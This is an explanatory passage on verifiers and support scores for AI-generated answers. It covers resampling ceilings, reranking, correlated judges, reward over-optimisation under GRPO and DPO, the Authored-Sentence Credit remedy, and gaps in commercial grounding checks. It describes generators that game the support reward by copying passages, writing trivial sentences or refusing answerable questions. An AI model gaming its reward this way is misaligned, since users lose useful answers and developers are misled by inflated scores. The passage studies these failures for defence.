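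In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this ceiling and measured its effect on programming tasks. Their verifier was the unit tests supplied with each task in the HumanEval benchmark, and they used a much larger set of tests to determine whether a program was really correct. They generated 200 programs per task, gave each correct program a value of 1, and tried several penalties for a wrong program that passed the supplied tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though they did not count computing time. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

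As in the table, this happened because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the hard tasks that remained. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose sharply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that weak models often could not match a strong one by retrying. Even with unlimited attempts, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o. A weak model can have a lower ceiling even when the tests accept a smaller share of its wrong programs, because it writes far more of them. Iyengar found that the tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. If the tests accept every correct program, a model that is right 5% of the time has a ceiling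 of 78% with $f$ at 1.5%, while one that is right 90% of the time has a ceiling of 97% with $f$ at 31%.

When the verifier returns a score, adjusting the acceptance threshold for each generator may avoid part of the rise in $f$. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models as verifiers. At a fixed threshold, 16 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger generator. After he adjusted the threshold so that each generator's correct answers passed equally often, 9 did, about as many as would be expected by chance.

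### Generating a correct answer and choosing it

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* uses public data from seven mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, including 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. With Llama 3 8B, the chance that at least one attempt was correct reached 98%. (Iyengar calls this chance "coverage", which here does not mean the share of questions that a gated system answers.) Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, levelled off near 43%. A correct answer that appears only a few times in thousands of attempts counts toward the 98%, but majority voting won't select it.

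Extra draws also help less when problems differ in difficulty. On average, the model solved a MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second generator. For one pair of models, mixing them gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points predicted by treating their failures as independent.

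Iyengar built a planner that uses a small labelled sample to decide how many answers to draw, which generators to use and how much checking to do. He calibrated it on half of the tasks and tested it on the rest. In the main comparisons, the planner's success rate was within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. For example, always using the strongest model fell about 12 points short on MATH, because some budgets were too small for even one answer from it.

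The planner counts an abstention as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. On a set of software repairs, with a single attempt, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 reduced the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the planner switched the verifier off. If wrong answers were worse than abstentions, the planner would need a different objective and might keep the verifier on.

### Choosing the highest score

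Reranking, also called best-of-N selection, picks the highest-scoring candidate, so the best accuracy it can reach depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Suppose 100 candidates, half of them good, fall into three bands of scores.

| Score | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 43 | 7 | 86% |
| Above 0.95 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

A threshold of 0.7 accepts 45 good candidates and 10 bad ones, so 82% of the accepted candidates are good. But the highest score band contains mostly bad candidates, perhaps because some copy a sentence about full-time staff word for word. With many draws, at least one candidate will usually score in that band and be selected.

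| Draws | Good answer shown, random choice above 0.7 | Good answer shown, highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | 78% | 74% |
| 16 | 82% | 60% |
| 64 | 82% | 42% |

As more answers are drawn, success levels off if the pipeline picks randomly among the accepted candidates, but rises and then falls towards 40% if it picks the one with the highest score. You would not see the problem from the AUROC, because it is about 0.83 for these scores if candidates in the same band count as tied.

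The highest scores can also be the most reliable, and reranking then does better than a random choice. On the software repairs, when there were at least two attempts, submitting the highest-scoring one beat every fixed threshold that Iyengar tried. Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, had mixed results. On the mathematics set MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose the answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge's verdict.

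High support scores can also be misleading. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an average faithfulness score of 0.978 for answers written without retrieved text and about 0.90 for answers based on retrieved passages. The scoring tool looked for contradictions with the supplied text, so it had nothing to find when no text was supplied. The experiment didn't involve reranking, but a reranker using the same score would tend to rank candidates without evidence above those with it.

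Calibration can be measured on only the answer the verifier selects for each problem, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does with expected calibration error. Drawing answers until one passes a threshold also offers some protection. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method is more accurate than best-of-N for the same amount of computing, and confirms the result on two sets of mathematics problems.

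### Judges that make the same mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several judges lowers $f$ if their errors are independent. If three independent judges each accept 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, the majority accepts 97% of good candidates and 3% of bad ones. On the hard question, where 5% of candidates are good, this raises the ceiling from 32% to 65%. But if all three judges accept the same 10% of bad candidates, the majority accepts them too, and the ceiling hardly rises.

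The eight language-model judges in Iyengar's MATH-500 data were closer to the second case. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. More judging lowers the ceiling on a question when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 questions, although overall success changed by at most 0.3 points.

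On GPQA, the same procedure accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 draws. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) also reports sustained gains on reasoning problems from drawing more answers and checking them more thoroughly together, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both generator and verifier. Repeated checking can therefore work well when most wrong answers fail most checks, but a developer has to measure whether they do.

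Two further experiments estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on entailment questions, a task close to support checking. Each question had labels from 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. The panel was never clearly better than its best member. Many of the questions divided the human annotators, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

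Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each was 91–93% accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another. Adding the small models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled its number of effective votes to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The number of effective votes is therefore a poor guide to which panel is most accurate.

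### Over-optimising a reward

Researchers who train language models on human preferences call a related problem over-optimisation or reward hacking. Selecting answers for a high score raises the score faster than the quality, because the reward model scores some of the selected answers too highly.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preference data, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one model picked the best of up to 64 summaries, it scored its picks higher than the other models did, and the gap was largest when the other models came from a different pretraining run. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time.

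Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the scores of five reward models helped. With the largest models, a separate evaluator preferred summaries chosen by a single reward model to the original generator's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an average of five models that shared their pretraining and to 90% for five that didn't. They also found faults that averaging could not remove, because every model in the ensemble made the same error.

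In these tests, reranking kept improving the summaries, while training the generator on the reward sometimes made them worse. One reason is that picking the best of $N$ answers can't make any particular answer more than $N$ times as likely, whereas training has no such limit. If the generator writes an answer once in a million draws, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however high its score.

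Reranking can still do harm when overrated answers are common enough. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case with one bad answer that the reward model rates too highly. The loss from best-of-N is then at least a constant times $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to a maximum, where $\varepsilon$ measures the size of the reward model's errors. Until that maximum is reached, quadrupling the number of draws doubles the minimum loss, because the bad answer is more likely to be among the candidates. This is a worst case, and an actual verifier may do much better.

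### How much of this applies to support scores?

The experiments on retries and judges by Stroebl et al. and Iyengar used programming, mathematics and science questions, where no supplied passage determines the right answer. Testing support scores directly would mean drawing more and more answers to each question, choosing one by its support score, and having people label the chosen answer at each sample size. The closest results cover only parts of such a test.

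GopherCite did much better on factual questions when it reranked 64 answers than when it drew only one, so extra draws can help. But this comparison doesn't show whether 16 draws would have worked as well, or how well 500 would have worked.

Hossain and colleagues also tested panels of judges on eight sets of claims from LLM-AggreFact, the support-checking benchmark. Two of their methods for ranking the panels' decisions accounted for errors the judges shared, but neither beat ranking by the size of the majority. They were testing how to choose which verdicts to trust, which is a different task from choosing which of many answers to show.

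The formula applies to any verifier that accepts or rejects. GauntletScore accepts 82% of supported claims and 23% of unsupported ones. If each answer contains one claim and these rates hold for every question, the ceiling is 78% when half of the candidates are supported, 47% when a fifth are, and 16% when one in twenty is. A pipeline that keeps retrying on questions its documents barely cover would therefore show mostly unsupported answers, even with one of the best verifiers available.

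### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer answers. A developer can label the answers the system would show after one, two, four and eight draws, then choose the number of draws with the highest value under the cost rule. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more formal version, HedgeTune, which finds how strongly to select for a high reward before quality starts to fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalizes the scores of unfamiliar answers, so they need a higher score before the penalty to win.

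Another option is to raise the threshold after each rejection. A rejection is evidence that the question is hard, so if the score was calibrated on first candidates, a fixed threshold accepts answers that are less likely to be good with each retry. In the mixture of 80 easy and 20 hard questions, 49% of first candidates are good, but after three rejections, only 22% of the next candidates are. The odds formula for a changed share raises the threshold for the fourth candidate from 0.80 to 0.93.

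A second verifier of a different kind can check the chosen answer. Suppose the system draws ten answers to the hard question, and the second verifier has the same acceptance rates as the first but makes independent errors. The share of questions with a bad answer then falls from 53% to 5%, while the share with a good answer falls only from 25% to 23%. If the second verifier instead accepts half of the bad answers that got past the first, 26% of questions still end with a bad answer. Its false-acceptance rate therefore has to be measured on answers the first verifier has already accepted.

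A check that works in a different way is more likely to make different mistakes. *T1* (2025) uses software tools to filter out wrong solutions before a small language model scores the rest. For the leave policy, a comparable check could test whether a passage cited for part-time staff mentions them. That would catch the answer "16 weeks" even if every language model accepted it.

The system can also abstain after a fixed number of attempts. In simulations on programming tasks, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted answer used 5–25% less of the budget with about the same success rate. Using the leftover budget on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by another 0.56 points on average. The tests used to check the programs rarely accepted wrong ones, so the extra attempts carried little risk. With a more lenient support verifier, the extra attempts would go to the questions on which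 an accepted answer is most likely to be bad.

To set a limit on attempts, the developer can record how many attempts each released answer took and audit the answers separately for each number of attempts. With the four-to-one weighting used above, the highest acceptable selective risk is 20%. If 12% of second-attempt answers and 30% of third-attempt answers turn out to be unsupported, the system should abstain after two rejected attempts.

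## What happens when the generator is trained on the score?

Drawing fewer answers and adding a second check keep some bad answers from the user, but they don't change the generator. A developer can also use the support score to train the generator to write supported answers more often. Developers usually do this in one of three ways.

- *Filtering.* The generator writes several answers to each training question, and the developer fine-tunes it on the ones that score highest.
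- *Preference pairs.* The developer pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one to the same question and trains the generator to favour the first. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- *Reinforcement learning.* The generator writes new answers throughout training, and the score of each answer serves as its reward. GopherCite used its reward model this way as well as for reranking.

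Filtering and DPO often use a fixed set of answers from the original generator. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the generator as it changes, so it can move the generator much further from its starting point.

### GRPO in plain terms

Most recent work of this kind uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the generator writes a group of answers, often eight, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. GRPO then compares the answer with the rest of its group:

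$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. If four answers earn 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes every token of the first answer a little more likely and every token of the last a little less likely, then moves on to the next question.

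Many versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's probabilities move away from those of the original model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength.

### Why this differs from a gate

A gate's false-acceptance rate applies to the errors that the generator makes without being trained on the score. Training on the score changes which errors it makes, because unsupported answers are rewarded only if the verifier accepts them.

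Suppose that 50 of the staff assistant's 100 answers are supported, and that the gate accepts 45 of the supported answers and 15 of the unsupported ones (the numbers are invented). Selective risk is 25%. After training on the score, 60 answers in 100 are supported, and the gate accepts 57 of them. But most of the 40 unsupported answers now resemble "16 weeks", with the right topic and words, and the gate accepts 33 of them. The generator has improved and coverage has risen from 60% to 90%, but selective risk has risen to 37%.

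Training also lacks best-of-N's limit on how much more likely an answer can become. With a KL penalty, training ideally ends with each answer's original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. At a common setting, $\beta = 0.04$, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 150.

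A generator can even raise its score when the verifier makes no mistakes, by writing sentences that are supported but of little use.

### Why copying raises the reward

*Copying Is Not Grounding* studies a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a verifier finds supported. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and a sentence counted as supported if it scored at least 0.5. The team called a sentence copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words taken from the passages. They called all other sentences authored, meaning written in the generator's own words.

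Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ authored, and the verifier supports a share $s_c$ of the copied ones and $s_a$ of the authored ones. With $\rho = n_c/n$ as the share that are copied, the reward is

$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n} = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

If copied sentences pass more often than those the generator writes itself, the reward rises linearly with $\rho$, even though the generator's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

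In answers sampled from Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the verifier rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from a quarter to three quarters raises the expected reward from 87.5% to 93%.

A better verifier would not close this gap, because copied sentences really are supported more often. Across 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth, human annotators marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

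Filtering has the same bias even before training. When the team picked the highest-reward answer out of eight, the picks contained more copied text than the average answer for every model and question set they tried. Fine-tuning on those picks would teach the generator to copy.

### What training on the reward did

The team then trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways to raise the reward. In the table, "copied" is the share of an answer's words that lie in copied runs. The table also gives the share of supported authored sentences that are trivial, meaning that the verifier would accept them given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the generated answer.

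| Training | Reward | Copied | Words | Trivial | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
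| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers got much worse. They shrank to a fifth of their original length, and 81% contained no authored sentence. Shorter answers tend to score higher because each sentence can lower the reward, while omissions don't affect it.

After plain GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B reached a reward of 99.8% with even simpler outputs. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and its exact match was 0.5%. It had almost stopped copying, so a developer who monitored only copying would have seen an improvement.

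The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and more of the sentences were trivial. The copy penalty lowered the reward in proportion to the copied share of the answer. This reduced copying, but the generator then declined 64.5% of the questions. These refusals must have earned a high reward, because the overall reward was 92.0%, and even if every other answer had scored 100%, the refusals would need to average at least 87% to reach that figure. Across all the models and question sets in the study, a language-model judge found that the passages fully or partly answered the question in 47% of refusals under the copy penalty.

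DPO did less damage, perhaps because it learned from a fixed set of answers. It still increased copying, even when the two answers in every pair copied almost the same amount. Well-supported answers tend to stay close to the wording of the passages, so training the generator to prefer them also teaches it to reuse that wording.

The team tried only one strength of each penalty per model. They argue from the $e^{R/\beta}$ formula that a stronger KL penalty would reduce both the shortcut and the useful gain, but they did not test this.

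### Authored-Sentence Credit

Another weakness of GRPO here is that it gives every sentence the advantage calculated for the whole answer. The team calculated how this would affect sentences in answers from the untrained models. Among the sentences whose likelihood GRPO would change, it would make 72% of the copied ones more likely, along with 59% of the trivial ones and 75.5% of the authored ones that were supported and not trivial.

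Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes what earns reward and what GRPO compares. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it is copied.
2. The verifier does not accept it when given the question in place of the passages.
3. The verifier accepts it when given the passages.

The credit for a sentence that passes depends on the verifier's score $p$. With the threshold at 0.5, it is

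$$r = 1 + \log_2 p,$$

which is 0 at the threshold, 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. A sentence that fails any test gets 0. ASC then calculates the advantage of each sentence by comparing its credit with the credits of all sentences in all of the group's answers.

The next example is invented and uses a group of only two answers to the question "How much parental leave do part-time staff get?" The verifier gives the maximum support score to every sentence it accepts.

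| Answer | Sentence | Type | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full-time staff get 16 weeks of parental leave. | Copied | +1 | −1 |
| A | Part-time staff get parental leave. | Trivial | +1 | −1 |
| A | Someone who works half the hours gets 8 weeks. | Authored, supported | +1 | +1 |
| B | Leave for part-timers shrinks in line with their hours. | Authored, supported | −1 | +1 |
| B | At half the hours, 8 of the 16 weeks remain. | Authored, supported | −1 | +1 |
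| B | All of this leave is on full pay. | Unsupported | −1 | −1 |

Answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 2/3, so GRPO encourages every sentence in A and discourages every sentence in B, including its two useful ones. ASC gives the three useful sentences a credit of 1 and the others 0. The mean and standard deviation of these credits are both 0.5, so the useful sentences get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The team's example, from Qwen3.5-9B, is a three-sentence answer like A. GRPO gave all three sentences +0.5, while ASC gave the useful one +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

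A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever any sentence in the group receives credit.

### Results under other evaluators

The team trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. Gemma-4-31B, a language model from a different family than the training verifier, judged which authored sentences were unsupported. A smaller MiniCheck model counted the supported ones. The table gives averages over the five sets for Qwen3.5-9B. "Sentence reward" compares sentences as ASC does, but rewards any supported sentence, including copied and trivial ones.

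| Training | Authored sentences that are unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 0.2% |

The copy penalty had by far the lowest error rate because it declined four questions in five. Over all 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC reduced the error rate by a median of 38% while increasing the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%.

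Both new tests helped. Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose from 22% to 33%, above the untrained model's 28%. Without the test for trivial sentences, the error rate doubled to 7.5% on ExpertQA, one of the question sets kept out of training.

Human annotators confirmed part of the gain. They checked one authored sentence from ASC and one from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B for each of 250 questions, without knowing which model had written which. They found 24.8% of the ASC sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% of the untrained model's.

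The evidence that readers would prefer ASC's answers is weaker. Two language-model judges rated them about as good as the untrained models' answers. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. The difference between 22 and 12 could be due to chance.

ASC also discourages abstention, because it rewards supported sentences but never rewards declining to answer. As a result, the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. The judge usually chose the refusal as the better response on those questions. A staff assistant trained this way would be more likely to answer when the policy documents do not cover the question, so it would still need a gate or a separate reward for justified refusals.

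The copy test compares only exact wording, so a generator could pass it by changing a few words. The team checked for this and found fewer near-copies than before training in 17 of the 20 combinations. ASC also uses the same verifier as the ordinary reward, so if the verifier wrongly accepts "part-time staff get 16 weeks" because every word appears in the passages, ASC will reward that sentence too. A company may also want its assistant to copy the right policy sentence word for word.

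### Rewards for individual reasoning steps

A support reward can work better when combined with a reward for the right answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) tested such a combination. It collected step-by-step reasoning from ten models and labelled each step as faithful or unfaithful to the supplied text. In the human-annotated part, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with an unfaithful step still reached the correct answer, so rewarding only correct answers would reinforce many unfaithful steps.

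Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained with GRPO. One version used only the word overlap (F1) between the final answer and the reference answer as its reward. The other added a reward from a 4-billion-parameter verifier that labelled each step. The table shows the share of steps that Gemma-4-31B judged faithful, and the answer F1 on questions that require facts from several passages.

| Model | Faithful steps, untrained | Faithful steps, answer reward | Faithful steps, both rewards | F1, answer reward | F1, both rewards |
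|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 68.2% | 64.8% | 74.1% | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| 4B | 74.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| 8B | 78.4% | 77.5% | 79.8% | 60.2 | 63.5 |

The answer reward alone made the reasoning less faithful in two of the three models. Adding the step reward more than reversed this and also improved the answers. The answer reward probably prevented the collapse seen with plain GRPO, since a generator that wrote "A song was released" would get no reward for its final answer.

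Some of the gain in faithfulness may still be superficial. Both the step reward and the faithfulness score are higher when most steps in a chain pass, so a model could raise them by padding its reasoning with safe restatements of the passages. The evaluators were also close to the training signal, because Qwen3.5-27B, the second judge, had helped label the verifier's training data, as had another Gemma model. For the 4B model, the step reward added only about one point with either judge.

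### Rewarding the judgment of sufficiency

An unrelated project with the same name trains a generator to say whether the evidence is sufficient. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, used fixed rules and annotated answers instead of a learned verifier. The generator must either quote its evidence and answer, or declare the evidence insufficient. The reward has stages, and a failure at one stage ends the scoring:

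- 0 for output in the wrong format;
- 0.5 for the right format but the wrong judgment of sufficiency;
- 1.5 for correctly declaring the evidence insufficient;
- 1.5 plus a bonus for correctly judging it sufficient, where the bonus measures how closely the quotation and answer match the annotated ones.

The team removed the necessary passages from about half of the training examples. A generator that always declared the evidence insufficient would therefore average a reward of only 1.0, which makes constant refusal a poor strategy. Copying doesn't harm the quotation field, which is meant to contain exact wording, and the reward scores the answer separately.

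The following results are for Qwen3-4B on 500 HotpotQA questions, with another language model judging the answers. ARENA is a reinforcement learning method whose reward does not account for missing evidence, and TrustAlign trains on preference pairs.

| Training | Correct answer when evidence is sufficient | Correct refusal when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% |
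| TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |

ARENA made the generator more likely to invent answers, and TrustAlign made it refuse nearly everything. GRACE slightly improved both correct answers and correct refusals. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, GRACE raised correct answers on the same dataset from 27% to 89% but cut correct refusals from 89% to 45%, even though it rewards both.

Zhao and colleagues also tested models trained to search for evidence before answering. On HotpotQA, these models correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient about 70% of the time, compared with 83.7% for GRACE. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to sparse outcome rewards, which reinforce a correct final answer even when the model misjudged the evidence. That explanation is plausible, but the models also differed in training data and size, and the test counted any request for another search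 as an abstention. On research papers, the same models judged sufficiency about as well as GRACE. The step-reward experiment by Pham and colleagues is better evidence for the mechanism because it changed the reward but kept the same model.

### Synthetic tasks with known answers

Developers can also avoid a learned verifier by building questions whose answers they already know. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question around each one. In some passages they replaced the true fact with a false one, so that a generator relying on memory would answer wrongly. This gave them 10,000 training questions without human labelling.

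Si and colleagues at first rewarded only correct short answers. The models learned to copy phrases from the passage and lost the ability to write longer answers. GPT-4o's average quality rating of Llama 3 8B's long outputs fell from 64.3 to 23.5. Si and colleagues didn't report a faithfulness score for this version because the copying had made it meaningless.

The CANOE method has the generator write a long answer followed by a short one. The short answer earns a reward if it exactly matches the known answer. To score the long answer, the system replaces the original passage with it and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns a reward if the model still finds the correct answer. With the long-answer reward added, the quality rating rose to 79.7. The share of long outputs in which MiniCheck, which was not used in training, found no unsupported statement rose from 66.6% to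 74.6%.

The second reward also has gaps. It would pass an answer that repeated the entire passage, or one that added an invented detail to the right fact. The improvement in quality suggests that the models did not just copy whole passages, but the reward does little to prevent such copying. Si and colleagues needed the separate quality rating to detect the original failure.

### Why the training verifier cannot be the only evaluator

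A rising training reward shows little more than that the optimisation is working. In the *Copying Is Not Grounding* experiments, the average reward rose from 83.5% to 92.7% with the KL penalty and to 90.6% with ASC. A developer choosing by reward would have picked the KL version, but both language-model judges preferred ASC's answers, as did the human annotators, by 28 pairs to 14 with 33 ties.

A second verifier helps detect answers that exploit the first one's mistakes, especially if it has different training data and a different underlying model. It won't necessarily detect copying, brevity or trivial claims. After plain GRPO, the smaller MiniCheck model, which had no part in training, accepted 96.1% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences, up from 82.5%. For Llama's answers about films and songs, it accepted 99.8%. Both verifiers measured the share of supported sentences, which had really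 risen.

The developer also needs measures that a generator can't improve by writing less. Exact match showed the damage in both cases. Without reference answers, the developer can count the supported authored sentences per answer and track length, copying and refusals. Refusal rates should be tracked separately for questions that the documents answer and questions that they don't. People should also read a sample of answers in full, because a sentence-by-sentence check can't detect when an answer leaves out what the user asked for.

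If the verifier used in training also controls the gate, the generator has already learned what that verifier accepts, and the gate may release nearly everything. The threshold and acceptance rates from before training no longer apply, so the developer has to label new answers from the trained generator to recalibrate the gate. Preferably, the gate should also use a different verifier from the one used in training.

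## How do bad answers get past a gate that works?

Fresh labels or a different verifier can repair a gate whose judgments have gone wrong, but a bad answer can also get through when the verifier correctly judges everything it receives. The system may never check the answer, check only part of it, or give the verifier different evidence than it gave the generator. The evidence itself may be wrong, or the answer may not address the question. An answer can also cite a passage that the generator never used.

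Google's check-grounding service and Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check, both commercial, illustrate several of these gaps. The table is based on Google Cloud and AWS documentation.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Answer and reference texts | Answer, reference texts and question |
| Scores | Support | Support (called grounding) and relevance to the question |
| Unit of support score | Whole answer, and optionally each sentence | Whole answer |
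| Threshold | 0.6 by default, for citing a text | Set by the developer, for blocking an answer; 0.7 in AWS's example |
| Longest answer | 4,096 words and full stops | 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words |
| Most evidence | 200 texts of up to 10,000 characters each | 100,000 characters |
| Low-scoring answer | The application decides | Amazon blocks it or only reports the result |

The same threshold has different effects in different services. Google's threshold of 0.6 sets how strong the evidence must be before the service cites it, and does not block anything. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7 for its hallucination check, where a higher threshold flags fewer answers. A developer who copied a strict Amazon threshold of 0.9 into OpenAI's check would therefore make it more lenient.

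Even within Amazon's service, the same answer can get different scores depending on the tier. The default Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences such as "someone on half the hours gets 8 weeks". The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation. If a developer on the Standard tier updates the settings without naming the tier, Amazon resets it to Classic, and the threshold chosen for Standard scores then applies to Classic scores.

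### The answer reaches the user unchecked

Chat applications often stream an answer, showing each piece of text as it is generated. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's default mode holds each piece until it has been scanned. An asynchronous mode sends the pieces immediately and scans them in the background. If the scan finds a problem, later pieces are blocked, but an employee may already have read "You get 16 weeks".

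Relevance is harder to judge when a response is streamed. Amazon's check counts the whole response as relevant if any chunk is, so it can't flag a response as irrelevant until it has checked the last chunk. AWS warns that a streaming user may therefore receive an entire irrelevant answer before the service flags it.

Portkey, which provides a gateway between applications and language models, documents a design in which the check runs even later. The gateway forwards the whole answer and an end-of-stream marker, then runs the check and sends the verdict as an extra piece. The application has to act on that verdict, but will miss it if it stops reading at the marker.

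The safest fix is to hold the whole answer until the verifier has checked it. Google advertises a check that takes under half a second, but most of the wait comes from generating the answer. If generation takes eight seconds, a user who could have started reading almost immediately waits more than eight seconds. Releasing one checked sentence at a time shortens the wait, but the verifier then checks each sentence without the ones that follow it.

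A check can also fail to run. Microsoft documents this for its Azure content filter, which checks for harmful content rather than missing support. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes unfiltered and returns the usual success code, so the application has to look for an error message inside the response. OpenAI's Guardrails library also continues by default when a check fails to run, and returns the value for "not triggered". A strict setting makes it raise an error instead.

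Even a perfect verifier leaves some risk if the system releases answers whenever the check fails. If a share $u$ of answers goes unchecked and a share $\pi$ of all answers is supported, and failures are unrelated to support, then

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{u(1-\pi)}{(1-u)\pi + u}.$$

A gate that correctly judges every answer it checks can still let bad answers through if it accepts answers when the verifier fails. If 2% of answers go unchecked and half of all answers are supported, about 2% of accepted answers will be unsupported. If only a fifth of all answers are supported, that figure rises to about 7%. The true figure could be higher, because checks on long answers are more likely to time out, and long answers contain more claims that could be wrong. Abstaining when the verifier fails removes this risk, but then the assistant can't answer during a verifier outage. Retrying once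 before abstaining would recover some of the lost answers but make users wait longer.

Sometimes the check runs but isn't set to block bad answers. Amazon's NONE setting only reports the result. agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* documents a similar "audit" setting that records the verdict and forwards the text unchanged, though the default is to block. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* offers a choice between annotating and filtering. These modes let a developer test a threshold on real traffic, but users are unprotected if the developer forgets to switch to blocking.

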